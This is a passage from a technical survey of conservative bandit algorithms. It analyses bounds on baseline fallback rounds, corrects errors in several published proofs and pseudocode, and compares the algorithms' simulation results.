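Inserting c turns 16 · 64/9 into 114 after rounding up, and 16e√2 into 62. Division by αr_l then gives the bound on the count:

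n_T ≤ 1 + [114d²(B√λ + σ)² / (αr_l(Δ_l + αr_l))] · [log(62d(B√λ + σ) / (√δ(Δ_l + αr_l)))]².

It holds for every T at once whenever θ* stays in the confidence set, and it requires λ ≥ max(1, D²).

### A missing factor in the preprint

In the preprint, Kazerouni and colleagues state this theorem without the factor αr_l in the denominator, but their proof there does not support that formula. The last inequality in the proof bounds αr_l times the count, and they state its right side as a bound on the count itself. With α = 0.1 and r_l = 0.5, the preprint's bound is too small by a factor of 20.

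The regret bound in the preprint has the opposite error, dividing by Δ_l + αr_l once more than the proof requires. The 2017 conference version corrects both formulas. The preprint also makes a different assumption on λ, namely λ ≤ D². It keeps the ratio D/√λ inside the logarithm and has 64 where the conference version has 62.

Readers who follow citations may still find the wrong formula. Lin, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, extend the method to a learner that knows only the probabilities of different conditions, such as a farm adviser with a weather forecast. They restate the count bound with the factor but cite it as Theorem 5. That is its number in the cited paper's preprint, which omits the factor. In the conference version, the count bound is Theorem 4 and Theorem 5 is the regret bound.

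### How large the linear bound is

When d = 4, α = 0.1, r_l = 0.5, Δ_l = 0, δ = 0.001, and B, D, σ and λ all equal 1, the first fraction is 114 · 16 · 4 / 0.0025, or about 2.9 million. The logarithm is about 12.7 and its square is about 160, so the bound is about 4.7 × 10⁸ fallback rounds.

The simulations with 100 actions used the same dimension, δ, λ and noise level, and ran for 40,000 rounds. The bound is nearly 12,000 times the length of those runs, yet by the end of them CLUCB's regret per round was already approaching that of the unconstrained algorithm. The formula would give an even larger bound for most of the simulated problems, because θ* and the feature vectors came from a normal distribution, which usually produces vectors longer than 1.

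Much of the bound's size comes from rounding in the proof. To get a compact formula, Kazerouni and colleagues replace the product of two different square roots of logarithms with one larger logarithm, multiply a constant term by an unnecessary factor, and round 4√2 up to 8. Keeping the original terms and finding the maximum by computer lowers the bound by a factor of 20, to about 23 million, which is still nearly 600 times the length of the simulated runs. The theorem establishes that fallback eventually stops, but it does not help a company estimate when.

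The formula is more useful for showing what makes the count large. With Δ_l = 0 the denominator is (αr_l)², so halving α more than quadruples the bound. If the best action always beats the baseline by at least 0.1, the bound in the example falls from 4.7 × 10⁸ to 1.3 × 10⁸, because every exploratory round then contributes 0.15 instead of 0.05 to the linear term. The bound on fallback rounds is therefore smaller when the baseline is poor, although each of those rounds adds more regret.

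The bound for independent actions depends on α mainly through 1/α. Its other denominators contain fixed gaps, so halving α only doubles the bound. When Δ_l = 0, the linear analysis uses no such gap, so only αr_l offsets the uncertainty.

### When the learner must also estimate the baseline

Both papers cover a baseline with an unknown mean. The test must then allow for the mean being higher than estimated, which raises the floor. For independent actions, Wu and colleagues obtain the same formula with 7L in place of 6L, provided that the baseline has been played more than 4L/Δ0² times. Otherwise, 4L/Δ0² is itself the upper bound on baseline plays. In the running example, the published formula becomes 200 + 3,500L, or about 63,500 at 10,000 rounds. The constant 7 is also too small, because the proof again uses one radius where it needs two, this time for the baseline's upper bound as well.

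For linear rewards with an unknown baseline reward, Kazerouni and colleagues use a modified algorithm, CLUCB2. The corresponding expression in their regret bound has (αr_l)² in the denominator whatever the value of Δ_l, so a large baseline gap no longer reduces it. For the parameters above, the expression is about 5.4 × 10⁸, compared with 4.7 × 10⁸ when the baseline reward is known. Not knowing the baseline reward therefore adds little to the bound, but both bounds are too loose to show much about how many more fallback rounds the learner would need in practice.

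### Whether the bound grows with the length of the run

T does not appear in the linear bound. Kazerouni and colleagues call this "a clear improvement" over the 2016 result, in which the regret from being conservative grows with time. The published 2016 formula does grow, since L = ψ(T) increases with T, but the growth comes from a simplification in the proof. Conservative UCB also has a constant bound.

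The algorithm computes each radius from the action's play count s, without using T, the length of the run. In the proof, Wu and colleagues replace ψ(s) with ψ(T), which is valid because s cannot exceed T and ψ is increasing. This shortens the formula but makes it depend on T.

Keeping ψ(s) again removes T from the bound, so every term is constant for a fixed δ. UCB can choose a poor action with gap Δ only while s ≤ 4ψ(s)/Δ². Since ψ grows logarithmically or more slowly, s eventually exceeds the right side, and the largest s that satisfies the inequality does not depend on T. For actions that earn more than the floor requires, the maximum of the pessimistic loss −a·s + 2√(ψ(s)·s) does not depend on T either.

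The bound of 29,200 for the running example came from this version of the calculation, so it holds for a run of any length. The same inequality also limits how late the last fallback round can be. If all the intervals are valid, it comes no later than about round 36,000, which allows for the exploratory plays that could come before it.

The effect of the simplification depends on ψ. With the tighter function and δ fixed at 1/10,000, the corrected formula 200 + 4,000L rises only from about 74,300 at a million rounds to 76,100 at a billion, because it depends on T through a double logarithm. With the simple function, it rises from about 417,000 to 582,000. The calculation based on each action's own play count gives about 121,000 at both horizons.

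The underlying observation is older than conservative bandits. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, a later version of their 2011 work, modify ordinary UCB so that its interval widths depend neither on the current round nor on the horizon. They prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the learner's total regret stays below a constant. In the earlier version, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues show that each poor action receives at most

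3 + (16/Δ²) · log(2K/(Δδ))

plays. For a gap of 0.2, four unknown actions and δ = 1/10,000, this is about 5,160, whether the run lasts ten thousand rounds or a billion.

For conservative algorithms, "constant in T" therefore means only that if the confidence bounds hold, the number of fallback rounds does not exceed a fixed limit at any horizon for a given problem and δ. This limit can be enormous, and it varies from problem to problem. For independent actions, it depends on gaps the learner does not know, so a user cannot calculate it in advance. The linear bound with Δ_l = 0 is easier to evaluate because it uses only quantities the user already has to supply or assume.

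The number of fallback rounds also depends on α. Wu and colleagues consider making the constraint stricter for longer runs by setting α = n^(−a), where n is the number of rounds and a is between 0 and 1. The regret from the constraint can then grow like n^a in the worst case. If α shrinks as fast as 1/n, the total amount the learner is allowed to lose stays constant as n grows, and Wu and colleagues call the problem "trivially hard".

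### From high probability to an expected count

The bounds so far hold with probability at least 1 − δ. In the remaining cases some confidence bound fails, and the proofs give no limit on the count except T itself. If C is the limit that applies when all the bounds hold, the expected count is therefore at most

C + δT.

With a fixed δ, the second term grows in proportion to the length of the run.

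The linear growth can actually occur, because an unlucky series of rewards can push the upper bounds of all the alternatives below μ0, after which the learner plays the baseline for the rest of the run. The count in Wu and colleagues' theorem includes all baseline plays, so it would rise by one in every later round. With normally distributed noise and a fixed δ, the probability of this is very small but not zero, and it does not disappear in longer runs.

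A user who cares about the expected count can reduce δ as the horizon grows. Setting δ = 1/T makes the second term equal to 1, but it also widens every interval, so C grows with log T. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use the same step to reconcile their constant bound with Lai and Robbins's 1985 result that the expected number of plays of any poor action must grow at least logarithmically. A high-probability bound can stay constant because it excludes the rare runs in which the learner is wrong for a long time, whereas the expected value includes them.

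The table shows the trade-off for the running example. The limit C uses the tighter ψ, evaluated at each action's own play count, with two radii.

| Rounds T | δ | Limit C if all bounds hold | Added term δT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1/10,000 | 29,200 | 100 |
| 1 million | 1/T | 37,200 | 1 |
| 1 billion | 1/10,000 | 29,200 | 100,000 |
| 1 billion | 1/T | 49,100 | 1 |

At a million rounds, the fixed δ gives a smaller bound on the expected number of fallback rounds (29,300) than δ = 1/T does (37,200). At a billion rounds, δ = 1/T gives the smaller bound, 49,100 compared with 129,200. The smaller δ, 1/T, also makes a violation of the reward constraint less likely, so a user may prefer it even in the shorter run.

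## How many fallback rounds are unavoidable, and what they cost

Conservative UCB and CLUCB eventually stop falling back, but the upper bounds don't rule out a better algorithm that needs far fewer fallback rounds. A lower bound answers this kind of question by showing that every algorithm that meets the constraint must lose at least a certain amount on some problem.

### The 2016 lower bound

Wu and colleagues fix α, the baseline's mean μ0, the number of alternatives K and the number of rounds T. The alternatives can have any means between 0 and 1, and the rewards have normal noise with variance 1. The theorem covers every algorithm whose expected total reward after T rounds is at least (1 − α)μ0·T for all such means. If

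min{μ0, 1 − μ0} ≥ max{1/(2√α), √(e + 1/2)} · √(K/T),

then for some choice of means the algorithm's expected regret is at least

max{ K / ((16e + 8)αμ0), √(KT) / √(16e + 8) }.

Here e is Euler's number, so 16e + 8 is about 51.5. The first term comes from the constraint. The second is the regret from ordinary learning, which an unconstrained algorithm also incurs.

The proof for the first term compares K + 1 problems. In the first, every alternative has mean μ0 − Δ, so the baseline is best. In each of the other K, one alternative has mean μ0 + Δ instead. To have low regret on all of them, the learner must play an alternative most of the time if its mean is μ0 + Δ and rarely if its mean is μ0 − Δ. Only the alternative's own rewards show which mean it has, so by a standard inequality from information theory, the learner must play it at least 1/(4Δ²) times on average, even in the first problem.

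Those plays lose a total of K/(4Δ) against the baseline across all K alternatives. The constraint allows a total loss of αμ0·T. Wu and colleagues set Δ = K/(4αμ0·T) so that the necessary loss equals the allowed loss. An algorithm that meets the constraint therefore cannot play every alternative often enough, and it has high regret on at least one of the problems. The condition on μ0 keeps all the means in these problems between 0 and 1.

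The constraint term is the larger of the two only when T < K/((16e + 8)α²μ0²). For a baseline mean of at most 1/2, the theorem requires T ≥ K/(4αμ0²). Both inequalities can hold only if α is below 1/(4e + 2), about 0.078. For a higher baseline mean, the condition on 1 − μ0 lowers this limit further. The table uses K = 4 and μ0 = 0.5 from the running example.

| α | Run lengths for which the constraint term is larger | Constraint term |
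|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | 1.6 |
| 0.05 | 80 to 124 rounds | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 400 to about 3,100 rounds | 15.5 |
| 0.001 | 4,000 to about 311,000 rounds | 155 |

At the running example's α = 0.1, the theorem gives a regret of at least 27.9 over 10,000 rounds, all of it from the ordinary term. This bound is therefore no evidence that the constraint adds regret there, although the fallback rounds in the trace add 345.

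The theorem matches Conservative UCB's worst-case regret bound up to constants and the confidence function L, so Wu and colleagues call the algorithm near-optimal. They also point out that the proof uses the constraint only at the last round. So even a learner that has to be above the floor only at the end of the run can do no better in the worst case, apart from constants and logarithms. In practice it usually does much better, because it can explore early. Lattimore's 2015 lower bound has the same form but assumes that the learner doesn't know μ0, while the 2016 theorem holds even if the learner knows it.

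### A lower bound for the running example

The inequality in Wu and colleagues' proof can also give a figure for the running example, if the constraint has to hold in every round with δ = 1/10,000. In a second problem, where all four alternatives have mean 0, only baseline plays earn anything, so a learner that explores in more than 10% of rounds breaks the constraint. The learner doesn't know which problem it faces, so it can explore more than that only once its data have made the second problem implausible.

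On the second problem, the probability of ever going above 10% must be at most δ. Suppose that in the running example the learner does so with probability at least 1/2. (Otherwise it spends at least 90% of the run on the baseline in more than half of all runs.) A reward from the 0.6 action contributes 0.6²/2 = 0.18 to the evidence against the second problem, and a reward from a 0.4 action contributes less. The inequality then requires an average of at least

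½ · log(1/(4δ)) / 0.18 ≈ 21.7

exploratory rounds before the share can rise. Each needs nine baseline rounds to cover it, so the learner needs at least 195 fallback rounds on average, which add 19.5 to the regret.

This limit holds for any way of choosing and testing actions, if the learner must be safe for all means between 0 and 1. In the trace, Conservative UCB falls back about 1,160 times before its first lower confidence bound becomes positive, and 3,450 times in total. Some of the difference between the limit and the algorithm's count may arise because the limit is weak, since it requires only enough evidence to rule out one very bad problem.

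### From the cost of exploring to the budget it needs

In *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2022) start from the regret of exploring without a constraint and calculate how many baseline rounds are needed to offset it. Their method is a reduction, which converts a known result about one problem into a result about another.

Let μ* be the mean of the best action. An exploratory round with mean reward μ falls short of the floor by

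(1 − α)μ0 − μ = (μ* − μ) − (αμ0 + Δ0).

The first bracket is the round's regret, so after t exploratory rounds the total shortfall is their total regret minus (αμ0 + Δ0)t. A learner has to lose some reward at first by exploring, but once it finds the best action, it earns αμ0 + Δ0 more than the floor requires each time it plays that action.

For many bandit problems there is a known minimax lower bound, which limits what any algorithm can guarantee on its worst problem. It typically has the form ξ√t, where ξ depends on the size of the problem. For K independent actions, ξ is of order √K. If the exploratory rounds have at least this much regret, the shortfall after t of them is at least

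ξ√t − (αμ0 + Δ0)t.

This is a quadratic function of √t. It reaches its maximum of ξ²/(4(αμ0 + Δ0)) after t0 = ξ²/(4(αμ0 + Δ0)²) exploratory rounds. By then the fallback rounds must have covered the shortfall, and each adds only αμ0 to the budget. The learner therefore needs at least

ξ² / (4αμ0(αμ0 + Δ0))

fallback rounds. Each has a regret of Δ0, so the regret from falling back is at least of order

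ξ²Δ0 / (αμ0(αμ0 + Δ0)).

Yang and colleagues give a lower bound on total regret that is, up to a constant, the larger of the expression above and ξ√T, the ordinary regret from learning. The run must be long enough to contain both the fallback rounds and the t0 exploratory rounds.

For K alternatives, the new term equals the 2016 term K/(αμ0) multiplied by Δ0/(αμ0 + Δ0), again up to constants. In the problems that Wu and colleagues use to prove their constraint term, this factor is always above 0.92, so the two bounds agree there. The 2016 theorem uses a baseline gap chosen in the proof, whereas the newer formula shows how the term changes with the gap, falling towards zero when the baseline is nearly as good as the best action.

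The reduction also gives lower bounds for linear rewards, where ξ is of order d, and for Markov decision processes. In the linear case, the learner must play the baseline in order d²/(αμ0(αμ0 + Δ0)) rounds. Kazerouni and colleagues' upper bound for CLUCB has the same form up to logarithmic factors, with the limits r_l and Δ_l in place of μ0 and Δ0, so CLUCB's dependence on d and α is the best possible in the worst case.

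### What the lower bound assumes

The proof in the appendix uses the worst-case problem for a particular number of exploration rounds. By the minimax bound, for any algorithm and any t, there is a problem on which the regret reaches ξ√t, but that problem can change with t. Yang and colleagues need the bound only at t0, where the shortfall peaks. On an easier problem, where the learner identifies the best action quickly, the regret at t0 and the number of fallback rounds may both be much lower.

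The appendix also fixes Δ0 before choosing the hard problem, but that choice determines the best action's mean, and therefore Δ0. To be rigorous, this step needs hard problems that all have the same best mean and differ only in which action has it. The proof also shows only that the expected regret is high, while the theorem states that the regret is high with probability at least 1 − δ. This doesn't follow, because a few very bad runs could produce a high average.

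Another premise is that the learner learns nothing about the alternatives from fallback rounds. This is reasonable when actions are independent and the baseline's mean is known. For linear rewards, Yang and colleagues explicitly assume that the baseline is unrelated to θ*. In the setting of *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*, the baseline is a random mixture that includes every action, so the learner gains useful data from playing it. The paper warns that one must check a conservative method's assumptions before applying its guarantee to such a setting.

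The lower bound on regret applies to learners with a constraint on total reward. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) accepts this bound and notes that its own constraint is stricter, because it applies to each episode separately. Any algorithm that meets the stricter constraint also meets the one on total reward, so the lower bound still holds for it, though the unavoidable regret may be higher.

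The constants are very small. For independent actions, the appendix gives ξ = √(K − 1)/27, where K now counts all the actions the minimax bound covers. That bound holds only from round K − 1 onwards, and t0 is that large only if αμ0 + Δ0 is at most 1/54. Once the sum exceeds 1/27, as it does in the running example, where it is 0.15, the argument with these constants doesn't prove that even one fallback round is necessary. The formula describes how the worst-case count changes with α, μ0 and Δ0, but it can't be used to predict the count on a given problem. Wu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both leave lower bounds for individual problems to future work.

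### Fewer fallback rounds can cost more

The same formula shows why the number of fallback rounds alone is a poor measure of regret. For αμ0 = 0.05, the table gives the order of the count and the regret per alternative, omitting constants and logarithms. The baseline's mean and α stay fixed, so a larger gap means the best action has a higher mean.

| Baseline gap Δ0 | Fallback rounds per alternative | Regret from them per alternative |
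|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 333 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 133 | 13.3 |
| 0.4 | 44 | 17.8 |

The further the baseline falls below the best action, the fewer fallback rounds the learner needs, but the more regret each one adds. With a gap of 0.4, each play of the best action earns 0.45 more than the floor requires, so this surplus soon covers the losses from exploration. With a gap of 0.01, the surplus is only 0.06 per play, and the learner needs more than seven times as many fallback rounds, though each adds one fortieth as much regret.

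When Δ0 is much larger than αμ0, the regret per alternative is close to 1/(αμ0) = 20, which is the 2016 formula without its constant. When Δ0 is 0.01, that formula overstates the regret by a factor of six.

The number of fallback rounds can behave differently if the baseline gets worse while the best action stays the same, because αμ0 then falls too. With α = 0.1 and a best mean of 0.6, the count per alternative falls from about 246 to 100 as the baseline's mean drops from 0.59 to 0.33. It rises again to 196 at a baseline mean of 0.1, because each fallback round then adds only 0.01 to the budget. The regret rises throughout, from 2.5 to 27 and then to 98. A company with a very poor baseline would need many fallback rounds and lose a lot in each one. Its floor would also be lower in absolute terms for a given α, so it might reasonably choose a larger α.

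### When the constraint tightens with the horizon

If α shrinks with the horizon T as T^(−a), the 2016 lower bound has a constraint term of order T^a and an ordinary term of order √T. The constraint changes the worst-case growth rate only when a is above 1/2, because its term then outgrows the ordinary one.

At a = 1, the regret is proportional to the length of the run. With α = 4/T in the running example, the theorem gives a regret of at least 0.039 per round on some problem, however long the run is.

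If α shrinks as the run gets longer, the number of fallback rounds depends on whether the gap Δ0 shrinks too. With α = 1/√T, μ0 = 0.5 and Δ0 fixed at 0.1, the formula without constants gives about 1,900 fallback rounds per alternative at T = 10,000 and 19,900 at T = 1,000,000. The count grows tenfold while the run becomes 100 times as long, so fallback rounds take up a smaller share of it. With a gap close to zero, the formula gives about 40,000 rounds at T = 10,000 and 4 million at T = 1,000,000, both more than the run contains. The learner may then never explore freely, but it loses very little by staying with the baseline.

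Wu and colleagues argue that even with a very small α the cost stays low if the baseline is nearly optimal and the other alternatives are clearly worse. For Δ0 of order T^(−b0) and a smallest positive gap among the alternatives of order T^(−b), they give a regret penalty of order

T^(a + min{0, b − b0}).

However, this doesn't follow from their regret bound. The bound contains a sum of Δ0/max{Δi, Δ0 − Δi} over all alternatives, including the best one. The best alternative has Δi = 0, so its term is 1 and the penalty stays of order T^a.

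Conservative UCB does incur this extra regret, because even with a single good alternative it needs fallback rounds until that alternative's lower bound is high enough. According to the 2016 remark, the penalty for a = 0.5, b0 = 0.3 and b = 0 should grow like T^0.2, but it actually grows like T^0.5. Because of the factor Δ0/(αμ0 + Δ0), a small gap Δ0 reduces the order of the penalty only if Δ0 shrinks faster than α, in which case the penalty from the best alternative is of order T^(2a − b0).

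### Two phases can be enough

Yang and colleagues show that a very simple algorithm, Budget-Exploration, matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors if it knows Δ0. It has the same two-phase design as BudgetFirst, which Wu and colleagues had dismissed because its regret was larger than UCB's by a factor of order 1/(αμ0).

The difference is in how long the opening block lasts. Suppose the bandit algorithm in the second phase has a regret of at most C√s after s rounds, for every s. After b baseline rounds and s further rounds, the budget is at least

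αμ0·b + (αμ0 + Δ0)s − C√s.

The last two terms are lowest when √s = C/(2(αμ0 + Δ0)), and their sum is then −C²/(4(αμ0 + Δ0)). A block of

b = C² / (4αμ0(αμ0 + Δ0))

rounds is therefore enough for a run of any length. Yang and colleagues leave out the 4, so their block is four times as long. Its regret is C²Δ0/(αμ0(αμ0 + Δ0)), which has the same form as the lower bound because C and ξ are both of order √K for independent actions.

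BudgetFirst opens with a block of baseline rounds long enough to cover UCB's worst-case loss over the whole run. But UCB needs many rounds to lose that much, and during those rounds the allowance grows and the best action earns a surplus. The additional regret in the 2016 analysis comes from ignoring this, so it isn't inherent to having two phases.

If the constant c in UCB's regret bound is 1, as in the earlier BudgetFirst calculation, C² is about 46 in the running example. The shorter block then takes about 1,520 rounds at a horizon of 10,000 and 1,550 at 100,000, compared with 13,500 and 43,000 for BudgetFirst. It is also shorter than the 3,450 fallback rounds in Conservative UCB's trace, and it would add only 152 to the regret.

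This comparison depends heavily on c, because the length of the block is proportional to c². Yang and colleagues cite a regret bound for UCB whose main term is 8√(KT log T). With that constant and a horizon of 10,000 rounds, the shorter block would last about 79,000 rounds, so the learner would never explore. The corresponding limit for Conservative UCB is 29,200 fallback rounds.

A user of Budget-Exploration must also avoid overestimating Δ0. If the true gap is 0.1 and the user enters 0.4, the block is only a third as long as it should be, and the algorithm has no safety test that could prevent a violation. Underestimating the gap is safe but makes the block longer than necessary. A user who doesn't know the gap can enter Δ0 = 0. In the example with c = 1, the block then lasts about 4,600 rounds, three times as long as when the gap is known, but its length still depends on the horizon only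 through the logarithm.

### The same rate without knowing the gap

For an unknown Δ0, Yang and colleagues propose LCBCE (Lower Confidence Bound for Conservative Exploration). It can contain any bandit algorithm that provides lower confidence bounds for its own choices. Suppose the learner has played the baseline n times and its own choices m times. Let Λ be the sum of the current lower bounds of those m choices and of the next proposal. As in Conservative UCB, the proposal is safe if

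μ0·n + Λ ≥ (1 − α)μ0(n + m + 1),

which is the same as

αμ0·n ≥ (1 − α)μ0(m + 1) − Λ.

The left side is the budget from the fallback rounds, and the right side is the largest shortfall that the lower bounds still allow.

The sixth line of the printed pseudocode has a different test, under which the learner falls back if Λ − αμ0(m + 1) is less than αμ0·n. At the start Λ is 0, so the condition holds and the learner plays the baseline. That play raises the right side and leaves the left side unchanged, so the condition holds in every later round, and an implementation that followed this line would never explore. The text of the paper correctly compares the shortfall with the accumulated budget.

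With UCB inside and the corrected test, LCBCE makes essentially the same decisions as Conservative UCB with the simple choice of ψ. What is new is the analysis. Yang and colleagues assume that, apart from logarithms, the inner algorithm has a regret of at most C√m after m exploratory rounds, and that its lower bounds are below the true means by at most C√m in total. The pessimistic shortfall is then at most

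2C√m − (αμ0 + Δ0)m,

whose maximum is C²/(αμ0 + Δ0). Dividing by αμ0 gives the same order of fallback rounds as Budget-Exploration. Without knowing the gap, the learner needs at most four times as many as in the shorter block above, because the uncertainty in its lower bounds doubles the √m term.

In the running example, with the tighter ψ and confidence bounds two radii wide, this argument allows at most about 38,600 fallback rounds. The published formula of Wu and colleagues gives about 72,500 after correction, and calculating separately for each action gives 29,200. The new analysis is simpler than the 2016 proof and tighter here, but treating all actions together makes it looser than the separate calculation.

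### A published lower bound that fails

Lin and colleagues claim a lower bound on the count itself for their version of CLUCB, in which the learner sees only the probabilities of different conditions. Let r_h be the maximum baseline reward and Δ_h the maximum baseline gap. They state that whenever θ* stays in the confidence set, at any horizon T,

n_T ≥ [d²(B√λ + σ)² / (αr_h(Δ_h + αr_h))] · [log(10d(B√λ + σ) / (√δ(Δ_h + αr_h)))]².

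The theorem's lower bound can't hold for every T, because a run of T rounds has at most T fallback rounds. For d = 4, α = 0.1, δ = 0.001 and all other parameters equal to 1, the right side is about 34,900, so the theorem would require that many fallback rounds even in a run of 1,000 rounds.

The proof tries to reverse the upper-bound argument by looking at the last exploratory round, in which the safety test passed. It relies on a lemma that, for any m ≥ 2 and any positive c1, c2 and c3,

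−c3·m − c1√m·log(c2·m) ≥ (16c1²/(25c3)) · [log(2c1√c2·e/c3)]².

With c1 = c2 = c3 = 1 and m = 2, the left side is −2.98 and the right side is 1.83, so the lemma is false. Its proof looks for the minimum of the left side by setting the derivative to zero, which leads to the equation

2 + log(c2·m) = −(2c3/c1)√m.

In the application, c2 is 2/δ, so the left side of this equation is positive and the right side is negative. The equation therefore has no solution, and the function keeps falling as m grows. In Kazerouni and colleagues' upper-bound proof, the logarithmic term has a plus sign, so their function has a maximum.

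Correcting the algebra would still leave the theorem unproved. If a test passes, the learner had enough budget but may have had much more than it needed. To prove that a large budget was necessary, we must show that the exploratory rounds lost reward or that the learner could not yet rule out such a loss. Yang and colleagues use the minimax bound to show that the rounds lost reward. Lin and colleagues have no corresponding step, and without the lemma their inequality gives only a negative lower bound on the budget.

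The paper's regret bound still has the right order in T. Because the learner doesn't see the actual conditions, the bound includes the term 4√(2m_T·log(1/δ)), where m_T is the number of exploratory rounds. This term grows no faster than √T because m_T is at most T, and showing this doesn't require a lower bound on n_T. But the paper also describes the loss from unknown conditions as a constant independent of the horizon. The proof doesn't support this, because the term grows with m_T, which grows with T.

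Lin and colleagues presented the paper at the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control in December 2022, so the lemma in the proceedings is also worth checking before citing the bound. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (Lin and Moothedath, 2026), a later paper by two of the same researchers, doesn't provide a substitute because it requires every action to earn at least a share 1 − α of the baseline's reward. Under that rule, a learner can't save up budget from past baseline plays, so the number of rounds needed to do so no longer has the same meaning.

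## Ways to need fewer fallback rounds

In the noiseless trace of the running example, Conservative UCB falls back about 3,450 times, but the constraint itself forces almost none of these rounds. If the safety test knew the true means while UCB still had to learn them, three baseline plays would be enough. In the trace, UCB plays each 0.4 action at most one more time than the 0.6 action, so exploration never reduces the true budget by more than 0.15.

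In practice, the test has to work without knowing the true means. The lower bound for the running example implies that any learner that is safe for all possible means needs at least 195 fallback rounds on average. The other 3,250 or so may be avoidable if the learner estimates its budget more accurately or finds something better to do when a proposal fails.

Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, ran a similar comparison in simulation between UCB, Conservative UCB and an "oracle" version of Conservative UCB whose test used the true means. Over 10,000 rounds, the oracle version had almost the same regret as UCB, while ordinary Conservative UCB had much more.

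### Falling back on a better action

The simplest change, which Wu and colleagues prefer in practice, is to fall back on the action with the highest lower confidence bound instead of the baseline. They say this gains at most a constant factor, but they omit the proof as "somewhat tedious" and give two intuitions instead.

One is that Conservative UCB's regret bound already matches the lower bound in the worst case, up to constants and logarithms, which leaves little room for improvement there. The other is that UCB plays all actions about equally often until it has enough evidence to drop the poor ones, so by the time one alternative is provably better than the baseline, the others have had many plays too. Soon afterwards they also pass μ0 or UCB drops them, and either way the learner stops falling back anyway.

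The change makes no difference in the noiseless trace, even under a stricter constraint. As α approaches zero, the pessimistic loss still peaks after about 1,250 plays of the 0.6 action, before that action's lower bound passes the baseline's mean, and the learner never falls back after the peak.

### Choosing among the safe actions

An action with a high lower bound is usually one the learner already knows well, so playing it again yields little information. Garcelon and colleagues instead use the rule that a reviewer of Wu and colleagues' paper had asked about. In each round their learner

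1. tests every alternative, not only UCB's favourite;
2. finds the action with the highest upper bound among those that pass;
3. plays it if that upper bound is at least the baseline's mean, and otherwise plays the baseline.

With Conservative UCB's own budget estimate, this rule would reduce the number of fallback rounds in the noiseless trace from 3,450 to roughly 1,500. The gain comes after round 1,290, once the 0.6 action has a positive lower bound. That action then passes the test earlier than the 0.4 actions, so the learner plays it while they still fail. After about 200 plays, the 0.6 action no longer uses up provable budget. The learner then builds the budget for most of its 0.4 trials by playing the 0.6 action, which has no regret, instead of the baseline.

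The worst-case regret bound doesn't reflect this gain, because Garcelon and colleagues count every round in which the learner plays something other than UCB's choice as a baseline round. They can show that the substitute is plausibly better than the baseline, since its upper confidence bound is at least as high, but not how often it is better.

### A tighter estimate of the budget

Conservative UCB estimates its past rewards by multiplying each action's lower bound by its number of plays. This assumes that every action's observed average was too high by a full radius at the same time, which is very unlikely. Garcelon and colleagues use the rewards that the learner actually received. If R is their total over m exploratory rounds, an action passes when

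(known baseline rewards from past fallback rounds) + R − w(m) + (lower bound of the action, or 0 if negative) ≥ (1 − α) · (baseline rewards over all t rounds),

where

w(m) = σ√(2mℓ) + (2/3)ℓ and ℓ = log(3m²/δ).

The allowance w(m) accounts for the random noise in the whole sum. It comes from Freedman's inequality, which applies to sums whose terms each have mean zero given the past. The reward noise has this property even though the learner chooses its actions based on earlier rewards. The test relies on both this bound and the usual confidence set. If each can fail with probability δ, the guarantee holds with probability 1 − 2δ. Splitting δ between them restores the theorem's 1 − δ.

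If the learner has divided m plays equally among K independent actions, Conservative UCB deducts √(Kψm) in total and the new test deducts about √(2ℓm), so the new test's advantage grows with the number of actions. For linear rewards, the old deduction is of order σ√(dm) and the new one is of order σ√m, which is smaller by a factor of √d.

With only four alternatives and noise of variance 1, the running example gains very little from the new formula. At the trace's last fallback round, after 1,040 exploratory plays, Conservative UCB deducts about 250 from its estimated rewards and the new formula deducts about 240. Earlier, the new formula is worse. After 129 exploratory plays, the rewards total about 61 and w(m) is about 85, so the learner's record would be valued at −24 under the new formula, whereas Conservative UCB never values an action's record below 0.

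The paper's test for checkpoints replaces a negative R − w(m) with 0, but its printed test for the every-round constraint doesn't. The same correction is valid there because mean rewards can't be negative. In the running example, a learner that followed the printed test literally would need about 235 baseline rounds before its second exploratory round, instead of 18 with the correction.

Garcelon and colleagues say they can't prove the new estimate is always tighter. Their regret bound has the same order as CLUCB's because the test still needs a lower bound for the next action, which brings the dimension back into the analysis. They do claim to reduce the limit on fallback rounds, ignoring logarithms, from 114 to 48 times d²(B√λ + σ)²/(αr_l)². However, the lemma behind this comparison has 2σ in place of σ. If B√λ equals σ, the leading term falls from 456 to 288 times d²σ²/(αr_l)², an improvement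 of less than a factor of two.

### What the two changes achieved in simulations

Garcelon and colleagues tested the changes separately and together on 70 random problems with ten actions each. Rewards were 0 or 1, the means lay between 0.25 and 0.75, and the baseline was the fourth-best action. They set α = 0.05 and ran the learner for a million rounds. For their main comparison, they picked the problem on which the full algorithm had the smallest advantage over Conservative UCB and averaged 40 runs.

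| Change to Conservative UCB | Reduction in regret on the least favourable problem |
|---|---|
| New choice among safe actions only | 12% |
| New budget estimate only | 43% |
| Both | more than 51% |

Choosing the safe action with the highest lower bound, as Wu and colleagues had proposed, reduced total regret much less than choosing the one with the highest upper bound. On the average problem, the reduction was larger and close to that on the best problem. The paper doesn't report the number of fallback rounds.

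The order of importance was different for linear rewards, with 30 actions in 100 dimensions and the sixth-best action as the baseline. On the least favourable problem, the new choice of action alone reduced regret by 38%, and adding the new budget estimate made no significant difference. The improved learner did slightly better than the oracle version of CLUCB, which is possible because the oracle learner still plays the baseline whenever UCB's first choice fails. The new budget estimate did help on average over all the problems.

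In another linear test with a stronger baseline (the third-best action), the learner played a safe substitute for UCB's choice in 38.7% of the first 5,000 rounds. CLUCB would have played the baseline whenever UCB's choice failed the safety check, and learned nothing about the other actions.

The paper's test on real data uses Jester, a collection of joke ratings. The learner had to find out which of 40 jokes a new user liked, with α = 0.01 and the tenth-best joke as the baseline. Over 100,000 rounds, its regret was less than half of CLUCB's. The rewards were simulated from a linear model fitted to the ratings, with artificial noise added, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the linear assumption fails.

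### Checking the constraint less often

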